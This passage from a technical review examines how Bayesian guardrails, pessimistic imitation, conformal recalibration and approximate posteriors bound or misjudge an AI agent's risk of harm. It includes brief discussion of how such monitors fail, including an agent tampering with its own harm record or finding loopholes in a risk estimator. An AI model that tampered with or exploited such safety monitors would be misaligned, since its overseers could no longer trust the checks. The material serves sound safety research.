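A small ensemble is then a poor substitute for the top set. Five independent draws from the exact posterior would have about a 0.0005% chance of including that model, and it would take about 4.8 million draws to raise the chance to 99%. The ensemble could still work without that model if, for each harmful action, some member gave it a probability as low as the demonstrator does. But omitting a model can never lower the minimum, so it never makes the imitator more cautious. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse ensembles where catastrophes are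 possible, unless there is a strong argument that the members represent all the relevant kinds of plausible model.

Some later theory measures uncertainty by distance instead of with a posterior. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent asks a mentor whenever its situation is far from those it has already asked about. The method therefore relies on nearby situations calling for similar actions. It aims to make the total chance of catastrophe approach zero, which is much harder than keeping the average risk low. For example, a risk of one in 10,000 per step leaves a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

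### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the top set as a guardrail for an agent that somebody else may have built. Before each action, the guardrail estimates the probability of harm and rejects the action if the estimate is too high. Suppose that a theory with 99.9% of the posterior predicts a 0.1% chance of harm, and a theory with the other 0.1% predicts 90%. The average is only 0.19%, but if α is below 0.1%, the guardrail uses the 90% estimate.

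Their main theorem has the same condition as the imitator's. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, for all contexts and times,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the top set

The proof is immediate because the true theory is in the set. The theorem holds even when the data come from an agent whose behaviour changes over time, so distribution shift does not break it.

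A second theorem avoids α but requires independent observations from a fixed distribution. The guardrail finds the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm, and uses that theory's prediction. With enough data, the prediction is at least as high as the true probability. Bengio and colleagues do not say how much data is enough, and an agent that learns as it acts does not produce such data.

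The guardrails were tested on an agent that chose among ten options for up to 25 rounds. Each option had a fixed average reward that depended on a hidden vector with 1,024 possible values. If any reward exceeded a threshold, an explosion ended the episode. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so both explosions and rewards were low. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the posterior average. With a prior weight of 1/1,024 and δ = 0.01, the theorem requires α to be below about 10^(−5), which is at the cautious end of the range.

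The bound's overall success rate was also misleading. With a large α, the bound held more often across all actions than the theorem promised, but these successes came mostly from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the estimate was usually too low.

Another problem arises if the agent can tamper with the record of harm. One theory may predict real harm while another predicts only recorded harm. Both fit the data equally well as long as the record is accurate, so more accurate data cannot show which is right. With a small enough α, the top set contains both theories, and the guardrail can reject the first act of tampering if the theory of real harm counts tampering as harmful.

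Estimating the bound with a neural network adds further errors. Before each action, the guardrail has to search for the plausible theory that predicts the most harm, and any error from an incomplete search makes the estimated harm too low. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for such errors and how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

### When none of the models is true

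All three worst-case schemes assume realizability. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda think this assumption is infeasible in many settings, because a computer model of a person will always differ from the person. They think the imitator will plausibly still avoid certain bad events if the best available model gives those events a low probability, but they have not proved this.

If no theory is true, more data can make a guardrail less safe. Suppose one situation in a million contains a hazard that always causes harm. Theory A gives harm a probability of only 1% there, but is right about everything else. Theory B is right about the hazard but slightly wrong about ordinary situations, where its average log loss is 0.001 nats per observation higher than theory A's. Theory A's error about the hazard adds only 10^(−6) × ln 100, or 0.0000046 nats per observation, to its own average log loss, so the posterior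 increasingly favours theory A. If the two start with equal weights and α is 10^(−8), theory B drops out of the top set after about 18,500 observations. The guardrail's estimate of the probability that the hazard would cause harm then falls from 100% to 1%, and there is a 98% chance that the hazard has not occurred by that point.

Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence. Theory A is closest in this example because KL divergence averages over all situations and the hazard is very rare.

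The imitator has a related problem if its models are neural networks that give every action a positive probability. The collection then cannot include a demonstrator who would never take some harmful action. If every network in the top set gives that action a probability of at least one in a million, the KL penalty for taking it whenever it is available is at most 13.8 nats per decision, instead of the infinite penalty in the theorem.

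## Why calibration on past data can fail for the action an optimiser picks

Engineers who cannot prove that their error bounds are valid can still test them on past cases. They measure how often the intervals contain the true value, then widen them until this happens as often as claimed. But an optimiser picks an action partly because of the error in that action's estimate, so the average coverage over past cases may be a poor guide to whether the interval for that action contains the true value.

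### An exact posterior needs no correction for selection

With an exact posterior and the right prior, selection does no harm. Smith and Winkler base their remedy on this fact. Given the data V, the posterior mean m_i(V) is the average true value of option i, and this holds for every option. The choice i* depends only on V, so once V is known, i* is known too, and

average true value of i*, given V = m_i*(V)

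The same argument applies to intervals. If, given V, each option's 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing that option's true value, then the chosen option's interval does too.

Suppose that the true values of a thousand options come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that each estimate has an independent normal error with the same mean and standard deviation. The highest raw estimate averages 4.58. Bayes' rule halves every estimate, so the highest posterior mean averages 2.29. The optimiser picks the option with that posterior mean, and its true value also averages 2.29. The posterior standard deviation is 0.71, and a lower bound set b = 2 of these below the posterior mean holds for the chosen option 97.7% of the time, exactly as often as for an option picked at random.

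The statistician Philip Dawid concluded in 1994 that for a Bayesian "no further adjustment for selection is required". Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, accept his reasoning but show that selection makes the prior matter much more. In the example, suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the designer still assumes 1. The lower bounds fail only 0.6% of the time across all thousand options, so a test would suggest they are too cautious, but they fail about a quarter of the time for the chosen option.

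Rasines and Young also discuss an objection by Daniel Yekutieli. Dawid's argument assumes that each new dataset comes with newly drawn true values. If the true values stay fixed and analysts report only the striking datasets, the posterior needs an adjustment. For instance, a university needs no correction to estimate each admitted student's ability from exam grades, but it does need one to estimate the average ability of all applicants from those same students' grades.

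The protection holds on average over the worlds that the prior allows, but a deployed system faces a single world with fixed true values. If all thousand true values were zero, the lower bound at the chosen option would fail 90% of the time. That world has almost no probability under the prior, so it hardly affects the average, but the average gives little assurance if the prior is wrong.

### How a variational approximation loses the ranking

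An approximate posterior can lose this protection even when the prior is right. Suppose the values of actions depend on two unknown parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, independent under the prior with a variance of 1.9 each. All the actions in the data are worth θ₁ − θ₂, so the data are informative about the difference but not the sum. After a certain amount of data, the exact posterior gives the parameters a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.9.

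The mean-field approximation, the most common form of variational inference, uses an independent bell curve for each parameter. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, give its solution for a normal posterior with covariance matrix Σ:

mean-field variance of parameter i = 1/(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

For two parameters with unit variance and correlation 0.9, the approximation gives each a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. It treats the parameters as independent, so it gives their sum and their difference the same variance.

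| Quantity | Exact variance | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| θ₁ or θ₂ | 1 | 0.19 |
| θ₁ − θ₂ | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| θ₁ + θ₂ | 3.8 | 0.38 |

The prior variance of the sum was 3.8, and the exact posterior leaves it unchanged because the data contain no information about the sum. The mean-field approximation reduces it to a tenth of that. Over many problems of this kind, a test on past actions with b = 2 would find that the intervals contain the true value 99.4% of the time, but for an action worth θ₁ + θ₂ they contain it only 47% of the time.

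This is a ranking error. Suppose the sum has an estimated value of 1.6 and the difference 1.4. With b = 2, the exact bounds are −2.3 for the sum and 0.5 for the difference, so the system should choose the difference. The mean-field bounds are 0.37 and 0.17, so the system chooses the sum. Raising b never changes this choice because it lowers both mean-field bounds equally. The mean-field approximation can also make the less certain action appear more certain. An action worth 0.9 times the sum has an exact variance of 3.08 but a mean-field variance of 0.31, which is lower than the mean-field variance of the difference.

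Margossian and Saul prove that, for normal posteriors, the mean-field approximation never overstates the variance of a single parameter. If many parameters all have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, it gives each about a tenth of its correct variance. Yet the KL divergence that training minimises, divided by the number of parameters, shrinks towards zero as that number grows, so an engineer who watched only the training objective could conclude that the approximation was nearly perfect. For non-normal posteriors, they found that the approximate variances were too small on average but not in every case.

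A different training objective does not solve the problem. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proves that when parameters are correlated, no approximation with independent parameters can match their variances, their precisions (the diagonal of Σ⁻¹) and the overall entropy all at once. In the example, an approximation with the correct variance of 1 for each parameter would give both the sum and the difference a variance of 2, and the system would still choose the sum.

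### Laplace approximations, dropout and ensembles

A Laplace approximation keeps correlations if it uses the full curvature of the loss, but it measures that curvature at only one point. *Walking on the Fiber* (2025) notes that it therefore ignores the rest of the posterior, which may have a very different shape. For large networks, the curvature matrix often does not define a valid Gaussian, and the usual repairs can introduce bias.

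The width can also depend on an arbitrary scaling of the network's weights. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, study networks whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten leaves every prediction unchanged. But it changes the curvature, as well as the prior width that the standard method picks from the training data.

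Pal and Rai's smallest example is a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = c × max(0, ax). Suppose the squared inputs in the data add up to the noise variance. If a = c = 0.1, their formula for the prior gives σ = 0.14 at x = 1. If a = 1 and c = 0.01, the network computes the same function, but σ is 0.79. In a larger network, each unit affects mainly the inputs that activate it, so rescaling some units can also change the ranking of actions. Pal and Rai's solution is to convert every network to a standard form first. Identical functions then get identical uncertainties, but those uncertainties may still be wrong.

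Dropout has a limitation that matters when the optimiser looks in a gap between clusters of data. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, consider networks with one hidden layer and dropout on its units. Given the first layer, the variance of the prediction is

Σ (variance of output weight i) × (activation of unit i)² + a constant

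Each squared activation is a convex function of the input, so the total is convex too. This means that on a straight line between two points, the variance can't exceed the larger of its values at the ends. Mean-field approximations have a similar limit on certain lines, such as those through the origin. On those lines, the variance at a point between the ends that is closer to the origin than either end is at most the sum of the variances at the ends.

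If σ is 0.1 at two clusters on opposite sides of the origin, it can be at most 0.1 between them with dropout and 0.14 with the mean-field approximation, even if the correct value in the gap is 1. Foong and colleagues found that accurate but compute-intensive reference methods gave higher uncertainty in the gap, so the error comes from the approximation rather than the network. They also prove that networks with two hidden layers can represent any pattern of uncertainty under either approximation. But training does not always find the right pattern, and they saw similar failures in deeper networks. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment in which a three-layer mean-field network recovered some of the missing uncertainty.

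An ensemble's spread depends partly on how its members are initialised. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) derives this effect for linear models with more parameters than data points. Training changes the weights only in directions that the data determine, so each member keeps its random starting weights in all other directions. If those starting weights have standard deviation α and the right prior has standard deviation τ, the ensemble's σ is α/τ times the exact σ. With α = 0.1 and τ = 1, the ensemble's σ is ten times too small, and multiplying b by ten corrects this scale error.

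A shared bias is harder to repair. If misleading training data cause all members to overestimate one action by 3, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the spread is about 0.2 and b would have to be 15 for the interval to reach the true value. For an action without the shared bias, a b of 2 is enough. *Position* (2025), a paper on what epistemic uncertainty estimates leave out, argues that bias is as central to epistemic uncertainty as variance is. It shows that the regularisation in ordinary neural networks can distort σ even when the network can represent the true function.

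### A thousand actions with 99% interval coverage

Suppose a system has a thousand actions, with σ = 0.5 for each and b = 2. For 990 of them the estimates are exact, and the best of these actions is worth 1. The other ten have an estimated value of 2 but are worth −3. An auditor who checks all the intervals finds that 99% contain the true value, which is better than the 95% that b = 2 normally implies. If the auditor checks only a random hundred, there is a 35% chance of finding no misses.

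The system picks one of the ten bad actions because its lower bound is 2 − 1 = 1, while no other action has a bound above 1 − 1 = 0. On average, 99% of the intervals contain the true value, but the chosen action's interval does not. Since σ is the same for every action, changing b does not change the choice. With b = 10, every interval is wide enough to contain the true value, so the validity event holds. The system still picks a bad action, now with a correct lower bound of −3. The theorem for a single decision still holds, but it guarantees only that the loss is at most 2 × 10 × 0.5 = 10, and the actual loss is 4.

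A modest increase in σ for the ten bad actions would have changed the choice. If their σ were 1.1, their bounds at b = 2 would be −0.2, and the system would choose the action worth 1, even though the intervals for the bad actions would still miss the true value by a wide margin. The choice depends more on σ being larger for the bad actions than on the intervals being valid.

The gap between average and chosen coverage depends on how far the policy moves from the distribution in the test. If intervals miss in a share m of cases under the reference policy, and no action becomes more than C times as likely, then

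miss rate under the new policy ≤ C × m

This is the quantilizer's bound on harm, where the harm is a missed interval. Here m is 1% and the reference policy picks actions uniformly. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has C = 10, so its miss rate is at most 10%, and in this example it is exactly 10%. For the maximiser, C is 1,000, so the bound is above 100% and gives no protection.

### Large predicted gains where no gain is possible

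Researchers who design data-driven policies often face this problem when they estimate how much a new policy would improve on the old one. Many train a model to predict the outcomes of decisions, choose the policy it favours, and then use a model of the same kind to predict that policy's benefit. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, call this model-based evaluation. The winner's curse is another name for the optimizer's curse.

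A search of the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 found 55 papers that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 evaluated the policy with the same model that had produced it. The most common defence, in 25 papers, was that the model predicted accurately. Nineteen papers cited stable results and seven cited calibration. Nine gave confidence intervals for the improvement, but none accounted for the effect of optimisation.

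Bastani and colleagues then prove that these defences can all hold while the reported benefit is false. In their first construction, the model is too simple. A treatment has a level t between 0 and 1, and its true outcome rises in a straight line to a peak at t₀, then falls to zero at t = 1. Suppose the peak is 1 at t₀ = 0.99. A straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data from all levels, then has a slope of 0.995 and a mean squared error of only 0.0033. The line is highest at t = 1, where it predicts 0.995 but the true outcome is zero. An ensemble of such models would all give the same line, even if each were trained on separate data, so σ would be zero and no value of b would help.

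In the second construction, the model can represent the truth, but it is regularised. Each person has a trait x that averages zero, and the person's outcome is kx plus noise under either of two treatments. Nearly everyone in the data received treatment 1. The model has one coefficient for the general effect of x and another for any extra effect under treatment 1, and the data determine little more than their sum. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients, splits k equally between them. The model then correctly predicts kx under treatment 1 but predicts kx/2 under treatment 0, where the expected outcome is also kx.

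For anyone with a negative x, treatment 0 looks better than it is. If k = 10 and x = −1, the model predicts −5 for treatment 0, when the true value is −10. The model therefore predicts that the resulting policy will produce an average gain of k/(2√(2π)) per person, or about 2.0, but the real gain is zero. Bastani and colleagues prove that this false gain can persist as the dataset grows and the average prediction error vanishes, provided that treatment 0 also becomes rarer. With a failure probability of 5%, the constants in their theorem guarantee a false gain only above roughly 14 million observations, but one can arise in smaller datasets if the penalty outweighs the few informative cases.

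A simulation shows that the effect can be large with realistic amounts of data. Resettlement agencies in the United States assign refugees to cities, and earlier studies had predicted that algorithms could raise refugee employment by 22–75%. Bastani and colleagues simulated this assignment problem with 43 cities, using published figures on refugees' characteristics. Each refugee's chance of employment was the average of a personal effect and a city effect. All assignments had the same expected employment, because every place in every city was filled and no refugee gained more than another from a particular city.

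One study trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and optimised the assignment of 1,000 more. Model-based evaluation of a published algorithm, which used boosted decision trees, showed false gains of around 60%. Two other types of model gave smaller false gains, although their order changed in other versions of the simulation.

Bastani and colleagues also evaluated each policy with an ensemble of 250 models trained on resampled data. The false gain did not shrink for penalised logistic regression, because the models all made much the same error. It shrank for boosted trees but was still large. Random forests lost most of their bias in this simulation but still had sizeable errors in others.

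Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, who designed the published algorithm, responded with real data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026). They used importance sampling, which relies on the outcomes of refugees whom agencies happened to send where the algorithm would have. The original model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points over an employment rate of 33.7%. Importance sampling gave 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 28.8. A version that also used model predictions to reduce noise gave 9.6 points, with an interval from −4.5 to 23.6. When they pooled small locations, the estimates were higher and the intervals excluded zero.

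These results make it likely that the real algorithm has some benefit, which Bastani and colleagues never disputed. Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularisation made their models understate the differences between locations, which would offset the winner's curse, but in the ridge construction regularisation creates the false gain. The direction of the bias depends on the problem, and accuracy on past data does not reveal it.

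Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive a formula that cancels the leading term of the bias without retraining the model. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin object that such corrections mostly assume unbiased predictions for untried decisions. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), they instead choose policies partly by how likely each is to pass a significance test on separate data. The policy most likely to pass stays close to the one that produced the data and improves on it slightly.

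### Conformal recalibration

The main reply to these problems is that engineers need not trust σ, because they can measure how wrong it is. Conformal prediction does this with a guarantee that requires no assumptions about the model. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Set aside n cases with known true values that played no part in training.
2. For each case, compute the score |true value − estimate|/σ.
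3. Set b to the score that ranks (n + 1)(1 − δ) from the bottom, rounded up.

With 99 cases and δ = 5%, b is the 95th-lowest score. The proof requires the new case to be exchangeable with the 99, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take each of the 100 ranks, so it is no higher than b with probability at least 95%. This holds even if the model is badly misspecified and σ comes from a poor approximation.

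But the action an optimiser picks is not exchangeable with past cases. In the example of a thousand actions, the 990 good actions have a score of 0 and the ten bad ones have a score of 10. With 99 calibration cases drawn at random, the 95th-lowest score is nearly always 0. Recalibration then sets b to 0, which removes the pessimism. The guarantee still holds, since the estimate for a randomly drawn action has a 99% chance of being exactly right.

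A designer who knows how the distribution has shifted can correct for it. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to do this by weighting each calibration case by its probability ratio, π(x)/π_ref(x), and using a weighted ranking. The method requires the ratios, at least up to a common factor, and the true values of the calibration cases. It also requires that the relationship between an action and its true value stay the same.

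The ratios are often available for policies that start from a reference policy. A quantilizer gives equal weight to the cases in its top fraction and none to the rest. With q = 0.1 and δ = 5%, a finite interval requires at least 19 calibration cases in the top tenth, so about 190 in total. Under a KL penalty, the weight is proportional to exp(r̂/λ). With λ = 0.1, an answer that scores 1 has 22,000 times the weight of one that scores 0. A finite interval for a new answer that scores 1 then requires either 19 calibration answers that also score 1 or about 418,000 that score 0. With fewer, the method gives an infinite interval, which is correct but doesn't help the optimiser choose an answer.

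The weights are harder to find when the designer's own data determine the shift. A protein designer, for example, may train a model on measured proteins and use it to propose a new one. The proposal depends on the errors in the training data, so it isn't an independent draw from any fixed distribution. In 2022, Clara Fannjiang and colleagues addressed this problem with a method that treats each case in turn as the new one and calculates how likely the procedure would have been to propose it after training on all the others.

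This requires knowing the distribution of the original inputs and the design procedure's probabilities for every possible dataset. It also generally requires retraining the model many times, although shortcuts exist for simple models. The guarantee is an average over training datasets and proposals, so coverage for the designer's particular dataset may be below 95%. In 2024, Drew Prinster and colleagues extended the approach to several rounds of choices, where the exact weights quickly require too much computation.

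Adaptive conformal methods, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, make no assumption about the shift. They widen the intervals after each miss and narrow them after each success, so that the share of misses approaches δ in the long run. Some methods for safe optimisation build on this idea. However, the system must learn the true value after every decision, including the dangerous ones. And at δ = 5%, a system could have about 500 misses in 10,000 decisions, all on its most consequential choices.

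A cap on probability ratios gives a simpler guarantee. Because the miss rate is at most C × m, a designer who wants to keep it at or below δ can calibrate on the reference policy's actions at the stricter level δ/C. This covers every policy within the cap, even one that depends on the calibration data. For a miss rate of at most 5%, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would need calibration at the 0.5% level, which takes at least 199 cases.

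| Method | What the designer needs to know | What the method limits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal | True values for cases exchangeable with the new one | Average miss rate on such cases |
| Weighted | Also the probability ratio of each case | Average miss rate under the new policy |
| For shift from the designer's own choices | Original input distribution, and the probability of each proposal for any dataset | Miss rate averaged over datasets and proposals |
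| Adaptive | True value after every decision | Share of misses in the long run |
| Calibration at δ/C | Cap C on probability ratios, and true values under the reference policy | Miss rate of any policy within the cap |

A maximiser with a thousand actions and a uniform reference policy has C = 1,000, so it needs at least 19,999 calibration cases at δ = 5%. The ten bad actions are almost certain to appear among that many cases, and b becomes 10. All thousand intervals are then valid, including the one for the chosen action. The system still chooses an action worth −3, because recalibration multiplies every σ by the same number.

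## Measurements of approximate posteriors under distribution shift

Only measurements can show how often real approximate posteriors fail under distribution shift, since worked examples just illustrate how they might. Researchers have compared uncertainty estimates with actual errors on corrupted images, unfamiliar questions, human preferences and simulated robots. In most of these tests the shift has an outside cause, so the results are better evidence of how the estimates perform when the world changes gradually than when an optimiser searches for errors.

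### What the usual measures detect

For classifiers, the most common measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort predictions into bins by stated confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of predictions. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images. On 600 of them its confidence is about 90% and it is right 85% of the time, and on the other 400 its confidence is about 60% and it is right 50% of the time. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

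A classifier that is right on 80% of images and always reports 80% confidence has an expected calibration error of zero, even though its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Two other measures help detect this. The Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, and it penalises uninformative forecasts as well as miscalibrated ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half, so this classifier scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

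All these measures assess a model's confidence in a label, and that confidence reflects both epistemic uncertainty and noise in the outcome. A pessimistic scheme needs an error bar on a value, and good results on labels are only indirect evidence that a model can provide one.

### Corrupted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), the standard early comparison, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested ensembles, dropout, variational inference and several simpler methods. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on photographs corrupted by 16 distortions, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. They also tested models on news articles about unfamiliar topics and on advertising data with randomly replaced categories.

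Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates both fell as the shift grew, for every method tested. Ensembles of ten networks did best on most measures, and ensembles of five gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not help at medium or high levels of shift, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone. Variational inference did best on small images of handwritten digits but was hard to get working on larger problems. On shifted photographs, methods that approximated the posterior for only the network's last layer did worse than an ordinary network.

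Ovadia and colleagues also tested temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. Like b, that number comes from past cases and applies to every new one. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on clean test images, but the calibration error rose sharply under stronger corruption. On the advertising data, the model had a worse Brier score under shift with temperature scaling than without it.

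*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image models with three older ones on 95 corrupted versions of the ImageNet photograph collection and two sets of new photographs. The older models were overconfident and became more so under shift. The recent ones were underconfident on clean images. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of clean images and had a calibration error of 0.094, so its average confidence was about 77%. As the corruption grew, the recent models' accuracy fell, but so did their calibration error.

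This doesn't mean that the recent models recognised the shift. Hekler and colleagues found that shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in both old and new models, though by less in the new ones. The new models' underconfidence offset this rise, much as a large b would. Recalibrating on clean images removes that underconfidence. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016, but for EVA, another recent model, it raised calibration error by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest levels of corruption. An engineer who removes excess caution on ordinary data may therefore remove protection that the system needs under shift.

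The margin also does not hold in every case. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests satellite-image models on images with artificial cloud added. Under heavy cloud, temperature scaling left one model's calibration error almost unchanged (0.400 before, 0.403 after) because the scaling had been fitted only to clear images. Ensembles helped somewhat but left large errors. Replacing the final classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy, possibly because it becomes less certain as inputs move away from its training data.

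Hekler and colleagues tested single networks, so their results add more to the history of calibration than to the comparison between approximate posteriors. The corruptions in all three studies were chosen without regard to the model's errors. Blur, for example, makes many images harder to classify, but it is not targeted at the images on which a particular classifier is confidently wrong.

### Language models and unfamiliar questions

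An approximate posterior over billions of parameters is impractical, so researchers often build one over a much smaller set. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a language model by training a few added weights while the original ones stay fixed. A Bayesian version places a distribution over the added weights. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compares Laplace, dropout, ensemble and variational versions on Qwen3 models.

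The first finding is that fine-tuning hardly changes the answers on several popular question sets used in earlier work. On one set of science questions, for instance, accuracy went from 91.2% to 91.8%. On these sets, the Bayesian methods mainly adjust confidence on familiar material, which temperature scaling often does about as well with much less computation. Success on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a method will assign high uncertainty to the right unfamiliar cases.

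Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model's confidence much less reliable with little change in accuracy. Samplawski and colleagues report that, on a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, accuracy went from 50.2% to 51.3% while the average log loss rose from 1.75 to 4.76. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so the fine-tuned model must have been extremely confident in many of its wrong answers.

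Other studies change the questions after calibration. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) finds that overconfidence is the main failure under such shifts in four open language models, unlike in the recent image models that Hekler and colleagues studied. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates on some languages or subjects and tests on others. Its best method had a calibration error of 0.08 when the language changed, compared with 0.14 for the model's raw token probabilities. A related method did well on familiar questions but worse than raw token probabilities when the type of mathematics problem changed. This was probably because the relationship it had learned between token probabilities and agreement among answers did not hold on the new problems.

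*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes calibration from ranking. Some of the methods it compares had low calibration error on unfamiliar questions but were poor at predicting which answers would be wrong. This can happen on SimpleQA, one of its question sets, where the models answered only about 5% of questions correctly. A method that always reported 5% confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated there but useless for choosing between answers.

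The choice of uncertainty method seems to carry over between datasets better than the method's calibration does. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tests models that locate buttons and other items on a screen, and ranks uncertainty methods on each of four datasets. For the same model, the average rank correlation between datasets was 0.79, where 1 would mean identical order. An engineer could therefore reasonably pick a method on one dataset and use it on another, but would still have to check whether its error bars were wide enough on the new data.

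### When a nearly exact posterior does worse

These failures may come from the approximations, so one response is to look for something closer to the exact posterior. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, tested this idea with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples many settings of a network's weights, about in proportion to their posterior probability, and averages their predictions. The method takes so much computation that even a small network can take hours on eight processors.

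"Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift" studies cases in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not. In its motivating example, a Bayesian neural network with a nearly exact posterior was more than five percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network on clean photographs. On heavily pixelated versions, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network. On handwritten digits, one Bayesian network did no better than guessing when the images were brightened or covered with artificial fog, while an ensemble of ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

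Izmailov and colleagues trace the problem to weights that the data say nothing about. In the digit images, many pixels near the border are black in every training example, and black has the value zero. Let w be a weight that multiplies such a pixel. It has no effect on any training prediction, so the likelihood does not depend on it. If the prior treats w as independent of the other weights, then

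posterior(w, other weights)

∝ prior(w) × prior(other weights) × likelihood(data given other weights)

The posterior for w is therefore the same as its prior, so each posterior draw gives w a random value. Ordinary training usually adds a penalty on large weights, and because w appears only in that penalty, training pushes it to zero.

The difference is invisible until a border pixel lights up. Suppose 100 border pixels feed a hidden unit, each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, and static changes every one of these pixels to 3 or −3. Across draws from the posterior, their combined effect on the unit has a standard deviation of

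0.1 × 3 × √100 = 3

If the rest of the image contributes zero, the ordinary network's unit still outputs zero. In the Bayesian network, the unit's input is positive in half of the draws and negative in the rest. But the unit replaces negative inputs with zero, so its average output is 1.2. The static therefore changes the average prediction as well as the spread around it. In a model that is linear in its weights, the positive and negative effects would cancel in the average, and only σ would grow.

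Black pixels are the simplest case. If two neighbouring pixels have equal values in every training image, the data can determine the sum of their weights, but the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. Any corruption that makes the two pixels differ lets this undetermined difference affect the predictions. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for every exact linear dependency among the inputs, and they extend the result to convolutional networks, where the relevant dependencies are those within small patches of the image.

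Their experiments support this explanation. When they added noise only in the 50 directions where the training images varied least, the Bayesian network's accuracy fell while the ordinary network was hardly affected. When they added it in the 50 directions with the most variation, the two were about equally robust. The explanation also fits the pattern across corruptions, since static breaks dependencies between pixels, while shifting or rotating an image mostly preserves them.

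Izmailov and colleagues then designed a prior that gives little variance to weights in directions where the training inputs barely vary. This prior made the Bayesian networks much more robust, often about as good as ensembles. However, in a test where ten pixels revealed the right answer only during training, it lowered one network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%.

A more faithful posterior is therefore not necessarily more reliable. The fault here lies in the prior, which assigns border and central pixels the same probability of mattering. An exact posterior is calibrated on average over the worlds its prior describes, and handwritten digits are not typical of those worlds. Realizability was not the problem, because the ordinary network shows that good weights were available, and the sampling was close to exact.

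Ensembles avoid this problem partly because they approximate the exact posterior less closely. Each member is an ordinary network, so its undetermined weights are about zero. This helps when the new input is irrelevant, as static is. But if the input is a warning light that was never on in the training data, it has almost no effect on any member, so the spread of their predictions does not grow when the light comes on. An exact posterior would be more uncertain, which is what a pessimistic scheme needs. The accuracy results therefore do not prove that ensembles have the better σ for avoiding danger.

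Izmailov and colleagues found that their standard Bayesian networks were better calibrated than single ordinary networks on average over the corrupted photographs. But under heavy corruption they were much worse calibrated than ensembles, and on pixelated images and one type of noise they were worse than single networks too. These experiments used small image classifiers, and the same comparison currently requires too much computation to run on a large language model.

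### Reward models and human preferences

Pessimistic training of language models needs uncertainty about rewards, so the most relevant benchmark is *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich. It compares four ways to attach an error bar to a reward model:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks, each of which reads the internal features of a single frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, which also adjust the language model's inner layers
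- dropout with 20 random masks before the last layer of a language model fine-tuned on preferences, whose reward is λ times the log probability ratio to its reference policy
- a linear reward on frozen features, with a Laplace approximation for its weights

The last method uses nearly the same formula for σ as Jin and colleagues' linear theory, but its features are learned, so the theory's guarantee does not follow.

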